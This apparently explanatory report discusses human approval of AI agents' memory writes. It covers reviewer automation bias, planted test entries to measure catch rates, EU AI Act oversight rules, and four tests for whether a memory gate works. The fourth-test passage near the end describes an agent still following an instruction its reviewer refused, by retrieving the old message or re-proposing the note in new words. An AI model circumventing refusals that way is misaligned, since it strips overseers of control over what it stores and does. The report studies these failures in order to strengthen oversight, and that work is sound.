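The authors also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas a person supervising an agent has to follow a plan with many steps as it unfolds. This reply is less convincing for memory, because judging a two-line note is closer to judging a search result.

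The paper proposes many remedies but doesn't test them. One is a deliberate pause, in which the reviewer has to answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" For the staging note, an honest answer would be "that every later release will be as harmless as this one". Other remedies include:

- breaks that the software enforces
- rotation between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it
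- training in the kinds of error to expect
- regular practice at the underlying work without AI
- known errors planted to test reviewers

Training is unlikely to be enough. Green cites research in which it reduced people's tendency to defer to automated systems but didn't eliminate it.

Replacing one reviewer with another is a particular problem for memory because the new reviewer may be more alert but wasn't in the session that produced the entry, so they can't tell what the user meant. The paper also recommends that nobody review output whose approval would benefit them. The developer in the staging example wanted a quick release, which makes them a poor judge of the note, but they know that the permission was for one typo. For permissions that affect a whole team, the software could ask the developer what they meant and ask a colleague whether the rule should apply to everyone. This takes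 two people's time, so it makes sense only for a few entries.

### Planted test entries

A team could plant false test entries, such as "refunds under $500 need no approval", in its everyday review queue as well as in experiments. The software would discard each one whatever the reviewer decided, then show the reviewer whether they had caught it. At some airports, software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of bags and records whether the screener reports them.

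Anthropic's test of agent actions planted only one dangerous command in each session, so it can't show whether regular tests would keep people alert. No one seems to have published results from planting test entries in a live memory queue.

The test entries should resemble the errors that matter. A reviewer might reject every note as absurd as "feed the cat every 20 minutes" but approve every one like the staging note. A team should therefore report separate catch rates for false entries, overbroad entries, and plausible entries that an outsider might plant. It should also include entries it knows are sound, because a reviewer who expects tests could get a perfect catch rate by rejecting everything.

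Planted entries could also counteract the effect of harmful entries being rare. A developer who reviews 20 writes a day sees a real harmful entry about once every ten working days if 0.5% of writes are harmful. One planted entry a day would give them something to find much more often and add perhaps 8 to 30 seconds of daily review time.

Planted entries measure the catch rate of an approval gate more precisely than that of one reviewer. If ten developers each received one planted entry a day for 20 working days and together rejected 120 of the 200, the team's catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% range of roughly 53% to 67%. The range would be somewhat wider if some developers were much better than others, but still much narrower than the range from one developer's 20 entries.

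Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that the data could be used in performance evaluations. Reporting results only for the team as a whole would reduce this risk. They suggest a break, a change of task or more training when a reviewer misses a planted entry. For memory, the software could also return the other high-risk entries that the person approved that day so that they can be checked again.

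### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers human oversight, but only for systems that the law classifies as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, these include many systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI in products such as medical devices and machinery. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably be covered, while a coding agent that keeps notes about an online shop usually would not.

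The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with measures that suit the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware that they may rely on its output too much
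- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- stop it safely

Article 14 doesn't mention agent memory or require anyone to approve memory writes. It requires confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum. The provider of a hiring agent might choose per-write approval as an oversight measure, but it could also rely on others, such as letting recruiters inspect and reverse the agent's rankings.

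The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers, the organisations and people who use a high-risk system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This partly answers Green's worry about powerless front-line staff. But neither rule sets a catch rate that reviewers must reach. The definition of a deployer, which VDE quotes, leaves out personal, non-professional use, so the couple with the cat feeder would have no such duty.

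Neither article applies yet, as of December 2026. Both were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management, so companies still had no harmonised standard for checking whether human oversight works.

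### Four tests for a memory gate

The policies in Green's review that call for "meaningful" oversight suggest three conditions. Reviewers must understand how the system works, weigh all the relevant information for themselves, and have the authority and competence to disagree. None of the policies gives a way to tell whether a particular reviewer meets these conditions.

Some official guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign of rubber-stamping. This would be a poor test for memory review, because an approval rate is weak evidence of the share of bad entries that reviewers catch. Green argues that an algorithm that needs frequent correction should be improved or dropped. If half of an agent's proposed entries are unfit to store, its developers should change what it proposes before they ask anyone to review more.

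Green would require government agencies to show that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, first in experiments with ordinary people and then with the professionals who will use it. Agencies would also have to keep monitoring afterwards. A team could hold a memory gate to the same standard with four tests.

| Test | How to check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers have enough time and can see the source | Compare the time that careful review takes with the time available, and look at what the prompt shows | Half an hour for 400 entries, or 4.5 seconds each |
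| Reviewers can refuse without stopping work | Refuse an entry and see whether the agent can carry on | The release can't go ahead until someone accepts the note |
| Reviewers catch harmful entries | Plant test entries of several kinds, and compare the result with software alone | Nobody has measured the catch rate, or people add almost nothing |
| Refusals change what the agent stores and does | Refuse an entry, start a new session and give the agent a task where the entry would matter | The agent still follows the refused instruction |

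The second test covers pressure on the reviewer as well as software. Staged writes let an agent continue while an entry waits for approval, but a developer may still feel unable to refuse it if their manager counts how many entries they clear. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend removing targets that reward volume over scrutiny.

The catch rate reviewers need depends on the kind of entry. Catching one in five bad notes about commit messages may be acceptable, because those mistakes do little harm. For permissions to skip checkout tests, even a 60% catch rate would let through two in five bad entries, so a fixed rule is safer.

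The fourth test can fail even when the refused entry never reaches the memory file. If the agent can search old conversations, it may find the developer's original message about skipping the tests and treat it as permission. A background process might also reread the session and propose the same note in different words. Checking the file alone would therefore miss some failures that a new session would reveal.

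The tests also help assign responsibility after something goes wrong. If the prompt hid that the developer was correcting a typo, the software maker should answer for that. If the developer had 4.5 seconds to review each entry, the manager who assigned ten agents should answer for the workload. If planted entries had already shown that reviewers missed most overbroad permissions, whoever kept relying on approval would bear much of the blame. But if the developer had the original message on the screen, time to read it and complete freedom to refuse, it would be fair to hold them responsible for approving the note.
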